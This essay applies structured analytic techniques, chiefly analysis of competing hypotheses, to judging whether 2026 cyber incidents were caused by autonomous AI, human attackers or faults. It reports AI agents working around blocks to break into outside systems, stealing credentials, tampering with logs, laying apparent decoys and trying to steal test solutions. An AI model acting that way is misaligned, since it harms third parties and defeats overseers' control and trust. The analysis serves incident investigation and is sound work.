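# Judging under time pressure whether an incident was caused by autonomous AI, a human attacker or a fault: structured analytic techniques and statements of confidence

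## The question: an AI system acting on its own, a human attacker, or a fault

Attribution is a judgment about what or who caused an incident. In computer security it has mostly meant working out which person or group broke into a system. In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their own systems had broken into other organizations, and investigators now have to settle first whether any person was behind the harm. There are three broad possibilities. An incident is caused by autonomous AI if an AI system took the harmful actions and no person directed or intended them. It is caused by a human attacker if a person or group intended the harm, whether they worked by hand or through AI tools. It is caused by a fault if the harm came from a bug, a misconfiguration, a hardware failure or an operator's mistake that no person or AI system was using to pursue a goal.

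Depending on the answer, officials may consider a halt, meaning an order to stop some or all AI systems from running, training or reaching the network. They may have to decide within hours, though a proper investigation takes weeks. Intelligence analysts have long worked under this kind of pressure, and some use structured analytic techniques, which are written, step-by-step procedures that make an analyst's reasoning visible and open to challenge. The best known is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), in which the analyst uses a table to rate how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis, then looks for the hypothesis with the least evidence against it.

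### The causes, and a case that is hard to place

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on health care ran into blocks, worked around them, and got into the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and three other government systems, according to Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* (2026). An agent is a language model with a goal and tools, such as a web browser or the ability to run code, that chooses its own next step. The incident is an example of autonomous AI because the agent's task was research and it broke in on its own initiative to carry out that task.

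As an example of a fault, suppose a hospital technician loads a configuration file meant for the test network, and the appointment system stops. Patients suffer harm that nobody intended.

In the familiar case, a human attacker works by hand, typing each command to log in to a company's customer database with a stolen password they bought and copy the data. But a person can also hand nearly all of this work to an AI agent. Mediafax's *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială*, relaying Reuters, reports that Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, watched a Chinese-speaking hacker do this in the autumn of 2026. The hacker gave the agents instructions of fewer than 100 Chinese characters and let them work on their own. Within a few weeks the agents had tried more than 1,200 commercial websites and broken into more than 100, including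 sites of the machinery maker Deere and the engine maker Cummins. Finding and exploiting a weakness usually took about 23 hours for each successful break-in, and Fagerland put the cost of the whole campaign at about $5,000.

This hybrid is the hardest case to tell from autonomous AI, because an AI agent acts on the victim's servers in both. The hacker had accidentally left the control platform, an open-source tool named Cairn, open to the internet, so Fagerland could see how the agents got their orders and knew that a person was in charge. An investigator with only Deere's server logs would probably have seen software probing, failing, trying another route and getting in, and could have said little about who, if anyone, intended the break-in.

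The line between directed and undirected AI is not sharp, since, as the security executive Loris Degioanni told Live Science, "autonomy always begins with something a human hands it". The tracker *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) therefore uses a scale. In mid-November 2026 it listed 289 reported attacks since January 2023, and graded 197 as AI assisting a human, 67 as semi-autonomous and 25 as AI running on its own. These grades measure how much of the work the AI did, not whether anyone intended harm. The hacker's agents did nearly all of the work, but the hacker is still a human attacker. In the Australian case a person also set the task, but the task was research. The two cases differ in the person's intention, which leaves few traces on a server.

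### Why the cause matters to an official

If autonomous AI is the cause, the harm may continue until somebody shuts the system down, and other copies of the same model may be doing the same thing elsewhere. Shutting down AI systems does nothing to stop a person working by hand, and it may deprive defenders of tools they need. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that OpenAI's agents broke into in July 2026, said that it had detected and analyzed the intrusion largely with its own AI (Moyo, 2026, *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack*).

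In the hybrid case, a halt helps only if it reaches the models the attacker is using. Closing the attacker's accounts might do as much with far less disruption, and an order to AI companies may not affect an attacker who runs a downloaded model on private machines at all. If the cause is a fault, the remedy is to repair the system or restore its previous version. An official who treats the fault as an attack may keep the service offline for longer while investigators look for an intruder who does not exist.

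The legal consequences also differ. US prosecutors have long experience with human hackers. Tucker (2026), in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, reports that some legal experts expect a criminal case over an autonomous attack to face an extremely high burden, because there is no evidence that anyone designed the models with the intent to hack into other networks. Accountability would then depend on what the company knew and what guardrails it had built. A wrong attribution may therefore lead police to search for an attacker who doesn't exist, or let a real attacker avoid blame because the incident was attributed to an AI system.

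### Why the answer comes late

The evidence is scattered at first, because the victim has records of what reached its own servers, the AI company has the instructions and the model's output, and network or cloud providers may hold records of much of what happened in between. Live Science reports that OpenAI took almost three months to notify the Australian government in the Medicare case. Any Australian inquiry before then would have lacked the record of the agent's task. The AI company may also be slow to find out about an incident. AND Magazine's *The Intruder That Answers To No One* (2026), an opinion newsletter drawing on OpenAI's account, dates the Hugging Face break-in to July 11 to 13 and OpenAI's detection of it to July 19.

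Records may also mislead. Human attackers sometimes run false flag operations, imitating another group so that investigators blame it. This used to take considerable expertise, but Joe Saunders, who runs the security company RunSafe, argues in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* that AI makes it easier to copy another group's style, language and infrastructure. His reasoning seems plausible, though it is a vendor's opinion and isn't backed by a count of cases. AI agents can falsify records too. According to AND Magazine, outside investigators found that some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident tampered with logs.

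Early official statements often narrow down the cause without identifying it. After a series of US outages in November 2026, federal officials insisted that no foreign government was responsible, while senators kept asking for the root cause of a ground stop, an order that keeps aircraft from taking off. Even if the officials were right, the cause could still have been criminals, autonomous AI or a fault.

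### Evidence that fits and evidence that discriminates

Most evidence found in the first hours of an incident fits several possible causes. If a server records ten thousand login attempts in an hour, the source could be an AI agent acting on its own, an AI agent following a person's orders, a person running an old-fashioned password-guessing script, or a badly configured program that keeps retrying an expired password. Someone who already suspects autonomous AI will count the login attempts as support, even though they also fit the other three explanations.

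Evidence is diagnostic if it is much more likely under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book for CIA analysts, gives the example of a high temperature. It is good evidence that a patient is ill but poor evidence of which illness they have, because so many illnesses cause it. In the login example, a recovered message in which a person names the company as a target would be diagnostic, because it would be likely if somebody intended the break-in and, unless forged, very hard to explain otherwise.

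The chance of forgery matters because a judgment usually rests on two or three pieces of evidence. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer advises analysts to re-examine these and ask what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.

### Base rate, probability and confidence

The base rate of a cause is the share of similar incidents it accounts for, before anyone considers the details of the case. Heuer's chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities* includes a puzzle about attribution. During the Vietnam War, a fighter plane fires on an American reconnaissance aircraft at twilight, and the American pilot identifies it as Cambodian. In tests under similar conditions, the pilot identifies planes correctly 80 percent of the time. But 85 percent of the fighters in the area are Vietnamese and 15 percent are Cambodian.

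The plane was more likely Vietnamese, even though the pilot is a fairly reliable witness. In 100 such encounters, the pilot would correctly report 12 of the 15 Cambodian planes and mistake 17 of the 85 Vietnamese planes for Cambodian ones. Of these 29 reports of a Cambodian plane, 12 would be right, so the probability that the plane was Cambodian is 41 percent, while the common answer is 80 percent.

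People also tend to judge how common a cause is by how easily examples come to mind instead of by its base rate, and Heuer notes that recent and vivid events come to mind most easily. After a summer of headlines about rogue agents, incidents caused by autonomous AI are likely to seem more common than they are.

Probability, which the US intelligence standard calls "likelihood", is the chance that a judgment is true. Confidence is how sound the judgment's sources and logic are and how well the analyst understands the subject. Analysts state confidence as low, moderate or high and keep it separate from probability. For example, a stranger at a bus stop late at night says that the last bus has gone. He is probably right, say with a probability of 75 percent, since people seldom make such things up. But confidence in the judgment is low, because it rests on one remark from someone who may or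 may not know the timetable. A night porter who has watched that stop for years, and has seen the last bus leave by this hour on three nights out of four, would also say 75 percent, but with high confidence. Checking the bus company's app could change either person's estimate, but only the stranger's listener should expect to learn that 75 percent was badly off to begin with.

Likelihood and confidence are not fully independent. A 2024 research paper from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, illustrates this with two invented judgments. An analyst could plausibly say with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, but it makes no sense to say with low confidence that it almost certainly will, because weak grounds cannot support near-certainty. An official who hears "almost certainly autonomous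 AI, low confidence" should ask the analyst to revise the judgment.

### Where the techniques came from

Heuer wrote the articles that make up his book between 1978 and 1986, for internal use in the CIA's analytic directorate. They explained experiments in cognitive psychology to working analysts. He complained that analysts tend to pick the answer they suspect, find plenty of support for it, and stop, overlooking that most of this support fits rival answers equally well. Few people can check every piece of evidence against five hypotheses in their heads, so he had analysts put the hypotheses and evidence in a table.

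The techniques gained official backing after US intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons programs. In October 2002 the agencies judged in a National Intelligence Estimate, a summary of their joint view, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program, had biological weapons and had resumed making chemical ones. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found none of this. The WMD Commission, a panel appointed to explain the failure, called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their pre-war judgments in its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005).

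The commission's chapter on Iraq, *Case Study*, shows how analysts can rest a judgment on evidence that is merely consistent with it. Given Iraq's history, the commissioners thought it reasonable to start from the hypothesis that it still had such weapons. Over time, they wrote, this "hardened into a presumption". When Iraq tried to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, most agencies reasoned, correctly, that the tubes could serve in centrifuges for enriching uranium. But the tubes also had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, analysts took this for a cover story. By then almost nothing could have counted against the theory. Anyone who treats a clean server log as proof that an AI system wiped it makes the same mistake.

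A table of hypotheses might have exposed how little the tubes proved, but it would not necessarily have prevented the whole failure. The commissioners also blamed poor collection and the inventions of a source code-named Curveball, who supplied virtually all the reporting on mobile biological weapons facilities. A table filled with his reports would have contained the same false claims. The commissioners' other main criticism was that the agencies had not told policymakers how thin the evidence was.

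Congress had already ordered regular reviews of finished intelligence in the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004, a response to both the September 11 attacks and Iraq. Under the provision, now in the U.S. Code as *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity*, reviewers check whether a report describes the quality of its sources, expresses uncertainty or confidence properly, separates evidence from assumption and includes alternative analyses "where appropriate". It doesn't prescribe any particular technique. In 2007, Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) made these requirements standards for all the agencies. It called for levels of confidence without defining them, and ODNI's paper describes years of confusion as a result.

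In *From Mandate to Results* (2024), Thomas Fingar, who led the reform of analysis, describes most of the new requirements as repackaged methods that good analysts already used. He had a stake in defending the profession, but Heuer's articles, two decades older than the law, support him on this point.

### The order of work

An analyst begins by listing every hypothesis worth examining. For a cyber incident in 2026 there are at least four: an AI system acting on its own, a person directing an AI agent, a person working by hand, and a fault. The analyst then uses Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), mainly to set aside evidence that fits all of them. Heuer's eight steps for ACH don't include a base rate, so the analyst has to add one. This means starting from how often each cause lies behind such incidents, then adjusting for each diagnostic item by its likelihood ratio, which is how many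 times more probable the item is under one hypothesis than under another. After that, the analyst states a probability and a level of confidence. If the official must decide before the evidence is in, the analyst gives a provisional judgment and says at what time or after what event they will revise it.

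## How the cause was judged in the RubyGems and Hugging Face incidents of 2026

In May and July 2026, two organizations had to say what had caused an intrusion while they were still cleaning up after it. The first public statements about each intrusion described an attacker, but the cause turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing, and that nobody had told to attack either organization. The people involved published their judgments as they made them, so readers can trace which evidence changed those judgments and when.

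### RubyGems in May: an attacker with a puzzling aim

RubyGems is a public library of code packages for the Ruby programming language. Anyone can open an account and publish there. On Monday, May 11, new accounts began publishing junk packages by the hundred. According to TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure*, the first had appeared on May 5, and more than 2,000 arrived on May 11 and 12.

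SecurityWeek reports that the maintainers first blamed a "DDoS attack", a flood of requests meant to knock a service offline, when they closed registration on May 12. Maciej Mensfeld, of the RubyGems security team, posted on X about a "major malicious attack" that mostly targeted RubyGems itself. The Hacker News' *RubyGems suspends new signups* (2026) quoted him and added that nobody yet knew who was behind it. The next day, Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff* (2026) described RubyGems' engineers and staff as the targets. By then the maintainers were talking about spam from bot accounts, and Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the non-profit that runs RubyGems, called it "a coordinated spam-publishing campaign".

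These accounts disagree about the aim, but nearly all assume that a person or group had one. At first this assumption did little harm, because the maintainers removed the packages and kept registration closed for about four days, and they would probably have done the same whoever was responsible.

The most careful outside analysis came on May 13, when Edwards (2026), writing for the security company Socket, named the campaign in *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government*. He described more than 100 packages, many of which held copies of web pages from the London councils of Lambeth, Wandsworth and Southwark, such as meeting calendars and lists of agenda items. Edwards wrote that the campaign was "harder to classify" because somebody seemed to be using a code library to store and move documents already public on the councils' sites. It might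 be spam, a trial version of a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself), an automated scraper misusing RubyGems as storage, or a deliberate test of how far such libraries can be abused. He didn't choose between these explanations, but the scraper came closest to the truth.

Edwards was less cautious about the author. He took one well-chosen command as a sign of "confident, experienced Ruby authorship", and another detail as typical of someone who had tested the technique. The three different account keys looked to him like a precaution in case RubyGems revoked one. He also suggested that the attacker might be using the councils' sites to demonstrate an ability to attack government systems.

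These details all fit a skilled person, but they also fit a language model, which has learned from a lot of published Ruby code. Several agents working separately could easily end up with several keys. The details therefore didn't help to distinguish a person from an AI. None of the four explanations was an AI system trying to finish a task.

The best clue available in May was probably the mismatch between the skill involved and the low value of the data taken. A capable human attacker has little reason to smuggle out public council calendars, but an AI agent that needs those pages for its task and cannot open them directly has an obvious one. This is much easier to see in hindsight, because an analyst in May had no well-known case to compare this one with. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta began only in July to disclose that their own models had broken into outside systems, according to Axios'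 *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### RubyGems in September: the clues that led to OpenAI

The attribution changed on September 11, four months after the flood of packages. The Nightingale Collective, a non-profit research group, published a report by Spencer Kitts, Thomas Larsen and Sydney Von Arx, who believed that "internal OpenAI agents" had written the packages. A week earlier the group had shown that a swarm of agents had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* gives most of the clues that the researchers used:

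- The code looked as if a language model had written it.
- Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their name or in the field for the author.
- The agents had fetched 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Most of the other files were different, but similar in character.
- They had fetched them in the same ways. The researchers found 1,397 packages that mentioned r.jina.ai, a web service the wiki agents had used heavily, and many that mentioned example.com, which the wiki agents had used to test whether they could post.

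The first clue counts against a person working by hand, but a person with an AI coding tool would leave the same trace. The second points to OpenAI, though anyone who wanted to embarrass the company could have typed those three letters. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, found the resemblance to the wiki agents the most convincing, and he seems right, because a forger in May would have had to imitate habits that hardly anyone knew about until September. The resemblance also tied the packages to a case that OpenAI had already admitted.

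This clue couldn't have helped anyone in May, because nobody had yet reported on the wiki. The "oai" labels already existed, but Edwards was tracking only 155 packages and versions, and the author names he listed as warning signs were "x", "a" and "south".

Willison also quotes a comment in which one agent described its own code as a "malicious crawler" for Southwark documents. Some of the files in Edwards' report had names like evil.rb and hack.rb. Such wording would be close to a confession if a person had written it, but it is weaker evidence of intent when a language model writes it, because the model may have picked it up from hacking code in its training data.

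OpenAI then confirmed the incident. *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before Hugging Face incident, researchers say*, a Reuters report in The Standard, quotes a spokesperson as saying that the agents had used RubyGems to reach the internet for "benign tasks" and to retrieve public information. The admission was against OpenAI's interest, which is a reason to believe it. The word "benign" is less credible, because the researchers found that the agents had also tried to steal users' account keys on May 12, through a weakness that became known only in July. RubyGems said it had found no evidence that the attempt succeeded.

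RubyGems also said that it couldn't determine whether AI agents had created or published the packages. TechRadar attributes the researchers' report to RubyGems and says in its headline that RubyGems named OpenAI, but RubyGems never reached that conclusion from its own records. That attribution relied on researchers who had studied a different incident, and then on a statement from the company that ran the agents.

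Punto Informatico's *Agenti di OpenAI hanno attaccato RubyGems a maggio* reports that the agents published another 88 packages after registration reopened, the last on June 18. RubyGems could defend its own site, but it couldn't ask anyone to stop the agents because it didn't know whose they were.

The researchers understood from people in the RubyGems community that OpenAI had never told them about the episode. Willison thinks that either OpenAI couldn't find it in its own logs, even after the wiki and Hugging Face incidents, or it knew and chose not to contact RubyGems. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in late August, slightly favors the first explanation. It lists a file that agents wrote to Hugging Face on May 26 as the earliest confirmed write to an external platform, although the RubyGems uploads came two weeks earlier. But the list covers events connected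 with Hugging Face, and a company that wanted to keep the RubyGems episode quiet could have drawn up the same one.

### Hugging Face in July: the right mechanism, the wrong culprit

Hugging Face recognized almost immediately that an AI system was at work. Its *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) states that the intrusion was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". Staff used AI tools to reconstruct the timeline from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. They could tell what the agents had done and which credentials (passwords and access keys) had been touched, but they didn't know which model was behind the intrusion.

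"Autonomous" here described how the intrusion ran, without specifying whether a person had started the software to do harm. Elsewhere in the disclosure, Hugging Face wrote as if someone had. It referred to an "attacker" and said the agents might run on a jailbroken hosted model (one whose safeguards had been bypassed) or an unrestricted open-weight model, which anyone can download. Both options require a person who broke the safeguards or chose a model without them. Hugging Face did not mention a third option, that an AI company was running its own model with the safeguards off for a test.

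Hugging Face did notice one thing that fitted this third option. The agents' software appeared to be built on a harness for security research, a harness being the program that gives a model its tools and keeps it running. OpenAI's agents were in fact taking a security test. But a criminal might borrow a research tool too, as the hacker who attacked Deere and Cummins did with Cairn. (The next section puts this disclosure's evidence into a table and rates it against each cause.)

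An official who wanted to act on the disclosure would have had little useful information, since nobody knew which company's model it was or whether any company could switch it off. The disclosure also gave no reason to ask AI companies to check their own tests.

### What OpenAI knew, and when

OpenAI had been collecting the rest of the evidence for weeks. Its technical report gives these dates. Artifactory is the package server the agents could download software from, and ExploitGym is a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in programs.

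| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they concluded or did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports no conclusion |
| June 27 | An alert about scanning inside the research network | Traced it to ExploitGym agents; advised that the run need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Artifactory went down; responders then found an unauthorized user and altered settings | Someone or something had gained administrator-level control; they took the server offline |
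| July 17 | Hugging Face's disclosure of the day before | Contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | An alert about unusual activity linked to Artifactory | Traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the test; saw no link to Hugging Face |
| July 20 | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company | Its own agents had probably carried out the Hugging Face intrusion |

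Someone might have suspected an ordinary fault only during the July 4 outage, since servers often fail under heavy load. OpenAI attributes the outage to the high volume of agent activity, but doesn't record what staff thought that night. By the next day, staff had found signs of a compromise. They also revoked the agents' credentials, which suggests they suspected the agents.

They then blocked the routes the agents had used, told the company that makes Artifactory about the weakness, and resumed the cyber tests on July 7. The agents were back on the internet within a day. Responders had correctly identified the message board on June 27, but OpenAI says that the leaders in charge of incident response still didn't know about it in early July.

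On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a possible victim. It had read that an unknown agent system, apparently built for security research, had broken into Hugging Face, and twelve days earlier it had found its agents' test server compromised. Nobody seems to have connected the two events. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the contact to July 16 but otherwise gives much the same order of events.

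A routine request finally connected the two incidents. On July 20, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials found among the agents' files. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them, because its own investigation had shown that the intruder had taken them. This would have been a strange coincidence if the incidents were separate, but it was possible, because the agents had also collected Hugging Face access keys exposed on the internet, where another intruder could have found them. Hugging Face then reported that its evidence also contained the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account that the agents had used for storage. It is hard to see how two unrelated intrusions could have had all of that in common.

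OpenAI disclosed this on July 21. The next day, The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reported that the company held two of its most capable models responsible and was still investigating. The cause had been recognized nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face and four days after the disclosure that described an attacker.

Two companies with different records agree that the agents came from OpenAI, which is good evidence. What OpenAI's staff believed on each date is less certain, because that account comes from OpenAI. METR and Redwood Research, both independent research organizations, reviewed how the agents behaved, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to cover only July 7 to 13. That leaves out the June alert, the outage and the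 discovery on July 20. OpenAI also engaged the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. OpenAI's account is more believable because it doesn't flatter the company, which concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

The finding that no person directed the attack also depends mostly on OpenAI's records, such as the tasks it set and the reasoning the models wrote down as they worked. OpenAI says that none of the agents' tampering attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors see, but an outsider would have to take that on trust.

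Faults also played a part. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some of these may be impossible. They made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Calling the incident a fault would still be misleading, because the agents were pursuing a goal when they broke in. But readers told only that the cause was "autonomous AI" may miss that a badly built test pushed the agents towards the break-in.

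### Why the first judgments missed the cause

In both incidents, people worked out what had happened well before they knew who or what was responsible. Edwards could explain within two days how the packages worked, and Hugging Face had a detailed timeline by July 16. That order is natural because a victim's logs seldom show intent.

People assumed that a human attacker was responsible. This was a sensible starting point, as most earlier intrusions had a person behind them (the section on base rates gives the counts). But neither Edwards nor Hugging Face stated it as an assumption. They implied it with words like "attacker", "author" and "campaign", so nobody had to weigh it against the alternative. If Edwards had added a fifth explanation, that an AI agent was carrying out an ordinary task, he might well have ranked it last, but RubyGems would then have had a reason to ask the AI companies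 about it in May.

In each case, another organization held the evidence that established the cause. Hugging Face had the name of OpenAI's server in its files, and OpenAI had Hugging Face's credentials in its own. Either item alone was ambiguous. For instance, the server's name would also have appeared if a criminal had broken into OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face from there. Once the two companies compared their evidence, they identified the cause the same day. RubyGems had no such exchange for four months, and the Australian government waited almost three months for OpenAI to tell it about the Medicare break-in.

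Some of the difference between nine days and four months was luck. The July 19 alert was about the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which OpenAI says contributed nothing to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had stopped on July 13, OpenAI might have had no reason to look. But Hugging Face had the server's name and would presumably have asked about it eventually.

These two cases can't show how often investigators are wrong to assume a human attacker. They are well known because that assumption was wrong, and incidents in which investigators correctly blamed a hacker attract much less attention. Neither is a case in which someone blamed AI and the culprit was a person. There may also be more misjudged incidents that nobody has reopened, as Willison suspected in September.

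OpenAI stopped the test on July 19 before it had fully attributed the incident. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and when responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, they had not yet seen a connection with Hugging Face. They only needed to know that agents in one test were doing things they shouldn't. Even so, the response took five and a half hours, during which the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool.

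OpenAI has since set a time limit for severe alerts. If the teams on call can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, the company expects them to pause the activity. This is practical for a company that can read its own agents' records and stop a single experiment. A government official usually has no access to the records, and may be deciding about systems that many other people rely on.

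## Analysis of competing hypotheses applied to the three causes

On the evening of July 16, 2026, an outside official had only the disclosure that Hugging Face had published that day. It described an attacker, and four more days passed before anyone learned that OpenAI's agents had broken in during a test. Using analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), the official could have identified which parts of the disclosure rested on evidence and which on an assumption, but could not have discovered the agents' role.

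### Heuer's eight steps

Heuer sets out the procedure in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*. Each step produces something that the next one uses.

1. List the hypotheses. Analysts with different backgrounds pool their ideas and write down every explanation worth examining. Heuer wants a group because psychologists have found that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, and nobody can choose an answer that isn't on the list. Analysts may strike out a hypothesis that evidence has disproved. They should keep one that is merely unproven, because otherwise they will never look for evidence in its favor. More than seven may be too many to manage.
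2. List the evidence and the gaps. Besides reports and logs, the list takes in the analysts' own assumptions about how attackers or AI systems behave, since these often drive the judgment. For each hypothesis, the analysts ask what they would expect to see if it were true. If they don't see it, they write that down too.
3. Rate each item against each hypothesis. The analysts draw a table with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. They work along one row at a time, marking the item as consistent, inconsistent or irrelevant under each hypothesis. Heuer's example asks whether Iraq would retaliate after the US bombed its intelligence headquarters in 1993, using invented evidence. A public statement by Saddam Hussein gets the same mark in every column, because he might have said it whatever he planned. More frequent radio broadcasts to Iraqi agents are more useful, because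 they are likelier if Iraq is preparing to retaliate.
4. Refine the table. The analysts reword, add or merge hypotheses, add any evidence that has been influencing them unrecorded, and delete rows that don't help to tell the hypotheses apart. They keep the deleted rows on a separate list, so that others can check what they considered.
5. Judge by inconsistency. Now the analysts work down the columns and count the marks against each hypothesis. The one with the fewest is probably the most likely. Marks in favor count for much less, because anyone can compile a long list of evidence that fits almost any reasonable hypothesis. The result is a rough ranking, and analysts who disagree with it should look for the unrecorded factor behind their disagreement.
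6. Test the sensitivity. The analysts take the few items that decide the ranking and ask what would follow if each were wrong, incomplete or forged. This gives them a list of facts to recheck and assumptions to state openly.
7. Report all the hypotheses. The report gives the relative likelihood of each one and explains why the analysts rejected the others. Heuer points out that "probably true" can mean anything from a 55 to an 85 percent chance, so a decision-maker may need a plan for the alternatives. He also admits that many analysts dislike including them, because they make a report longer and less persuasive.
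8. Name the indicators to watch. The analysts write down in advance what would change their minds. Having done so, they will find it harder to explain such a development away when it comes.

### A table for July 16

The table below applies these steps to what Hugging Face had published by that evening. The human attacker has two columns because a person working by hand and a person directing an AI agent leave different traces. C means consistent, I means inconsistent, and a dash means the item is irrelevant to the hypothesis.

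| What Hugging Face published | Autonomous AI | Person directing an AI agent | Person working by hand | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many thousands of actions across short-lived sandboxes | C | C | I | C |
| Software apparently built on a security-research harness | C | C | I | I |
| Harvested cloud and cluster credentials | C | C | C | I |
| Decoy activity | C | C | C | I |
| No sign of tampering with public models | C | C | C | C |
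| Underlying model unknown | – | – | – | – |
| Inconsistencies | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

The intruder briefly used a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and then abandoned it. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 events and said that the intruder had moved through its clusters over a weekend. If all the events fell within 48 hours, there was about one every ten seconds without a break, and nobody types commands at that rate for that long. Someone running an ordinary script could match the number, though a script usually repeats a few fixed actions and can't work out what to do next. A fault gets a C (consistent) because a broken job scheduler can also start thousands of short-lived processes.

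The security-research harness is evidence against a person working by hand, who would not need a program for running AI agents. It is only moderate evidence against a fault, because a technician who mistakenly pointed a legitimate security test at the wrong address would leave the same trace, and Hugging Face said only that the software appeared to be built on such a harness.

Harvested credentials are a stronger reason to reject the fault hypothesis. A bug may expose passwords, but it doesn't collect them and use them to get into the next cluster. The evidence fits all three other hypotheses, since stolen credentials help with almost any aim.

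Hugging Face mentions decoys only once, saying that its AI tools helped to "separate genuine impact from decoy activity". A fault does not create deliberate decoys, but a human attacker might well lay a false trail, and an AI agent might do so on its own initiative. Agents that try many approaches at once also leave many abandoned attempts, which an investigator could mistake for decoys.

The lack of tampering is consistent with every hypothesis. A thief, a spy, an agent looking for one particular file and a fault in an internal system could all leave the public models unchanged. It would count against a person who wanted to spread malware to Hugging Face's users, but that is only one kind of attacker.

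Hugging Face does not know which model was involved, and this is not evidence about the cause. The analyst should remove it from the table and put it at the top of the list of questions to ask.

At step 4, the analyst therefore deletes the last two rows. Based on the count, the official can probably set aside a fault and a person working by hand. Autonomous AI and a person directing an AI agent both have no marks against them. Heuer advises analysts to consider merging hypotheses that the evidence can't distinguish. Merging these two would have been reasonable for Hugging Face's engineers, who had to remove the same intruder either way, but a mistake for an official, because a halt might stop an AI company's runaway test and do little about a criminal with a downloaded model.

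At step 6, the analyst can check how much the result depends on each row. If Hugging Face was wrong about the harness, a person working by hand has one mark against them and a fault has two, so the order stays the same. The decoys matter more, because an analyst might reason that an AI system trying to finish a task has nobody to deceive, and change that C to an I. The table would then favor a person directing an AI agent, which was the wrong answer, because of a single ambiguous phrase.

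A careful report that evening would have told the official that an AI agent system had almost certainly carried out the intrusion, and that the published evidence did not show whether anyone had directed it. Hugging Face reported the first part and added that the intrusion matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. An AI company's test that had gone wrong would also have matched that scenario.

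### What would have separated the last two

The first question was what the intruder wanted. Hugging Face had said that the intruder reached "a limited set of internal datasets", without naming them. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later technical timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and 13. Hugging Face's staff concluded that the whole intrusion was an attempt to steal the solutions to the test the agent was taking. In its first public statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) had described its models as "hyperfocused" on solving that test.

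A criminal would have little obvious reason to want the answers to a test of hacking skill. Somebody hoping to inflate a model's score might want them, so this aim doesn't completely rule out a human attacker, but it deserves an I (inconsistent) in that column. Hugging Face reached its conclusion about the aim after OpenAI had come forward, and wrote that it was an inference. But its staff presumably knew by July 16 which datasets the intruder had opened, and they could have asked who would want them.

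Investigators also need to establish who runs the model and the machines it runs on. The owners of the accounts and applications used in an intrusion may be bystanders. According to OpenAI, its agents stored files in an account that belonged to a user of another company's service and whose credentials were already exposed on the internet. They also launched part of the intrusion from an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform. Tracing either one to its owner would have led to a bystander, whereas the name of OpenAI's own server in Hugging Face's files pointed to OpenAI.

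The AI company's records are the most direct evidence because they contain the task the AI was given, but they need careful reading. A person had instructed OpenAI's models, as part of a test, to look for advanced ways of exploiting software, but nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face. An investigator who saw only a fragment of the instructions might easily have mistaken it for an order to attack.

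SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises readers to be skeptical of OpenAI's account until someone corroborates it, because a story about a model escaping and hacking a partner also advertises the model. The matching credentials and server name largely remove the doubt about whose agents they were, but they don't corroborate OpenAI's account of the task.

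### GTG-1002: similar traces, with people in charge

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case in which people did direct the AI. In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to attack about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group succeeded in a handful of cases.

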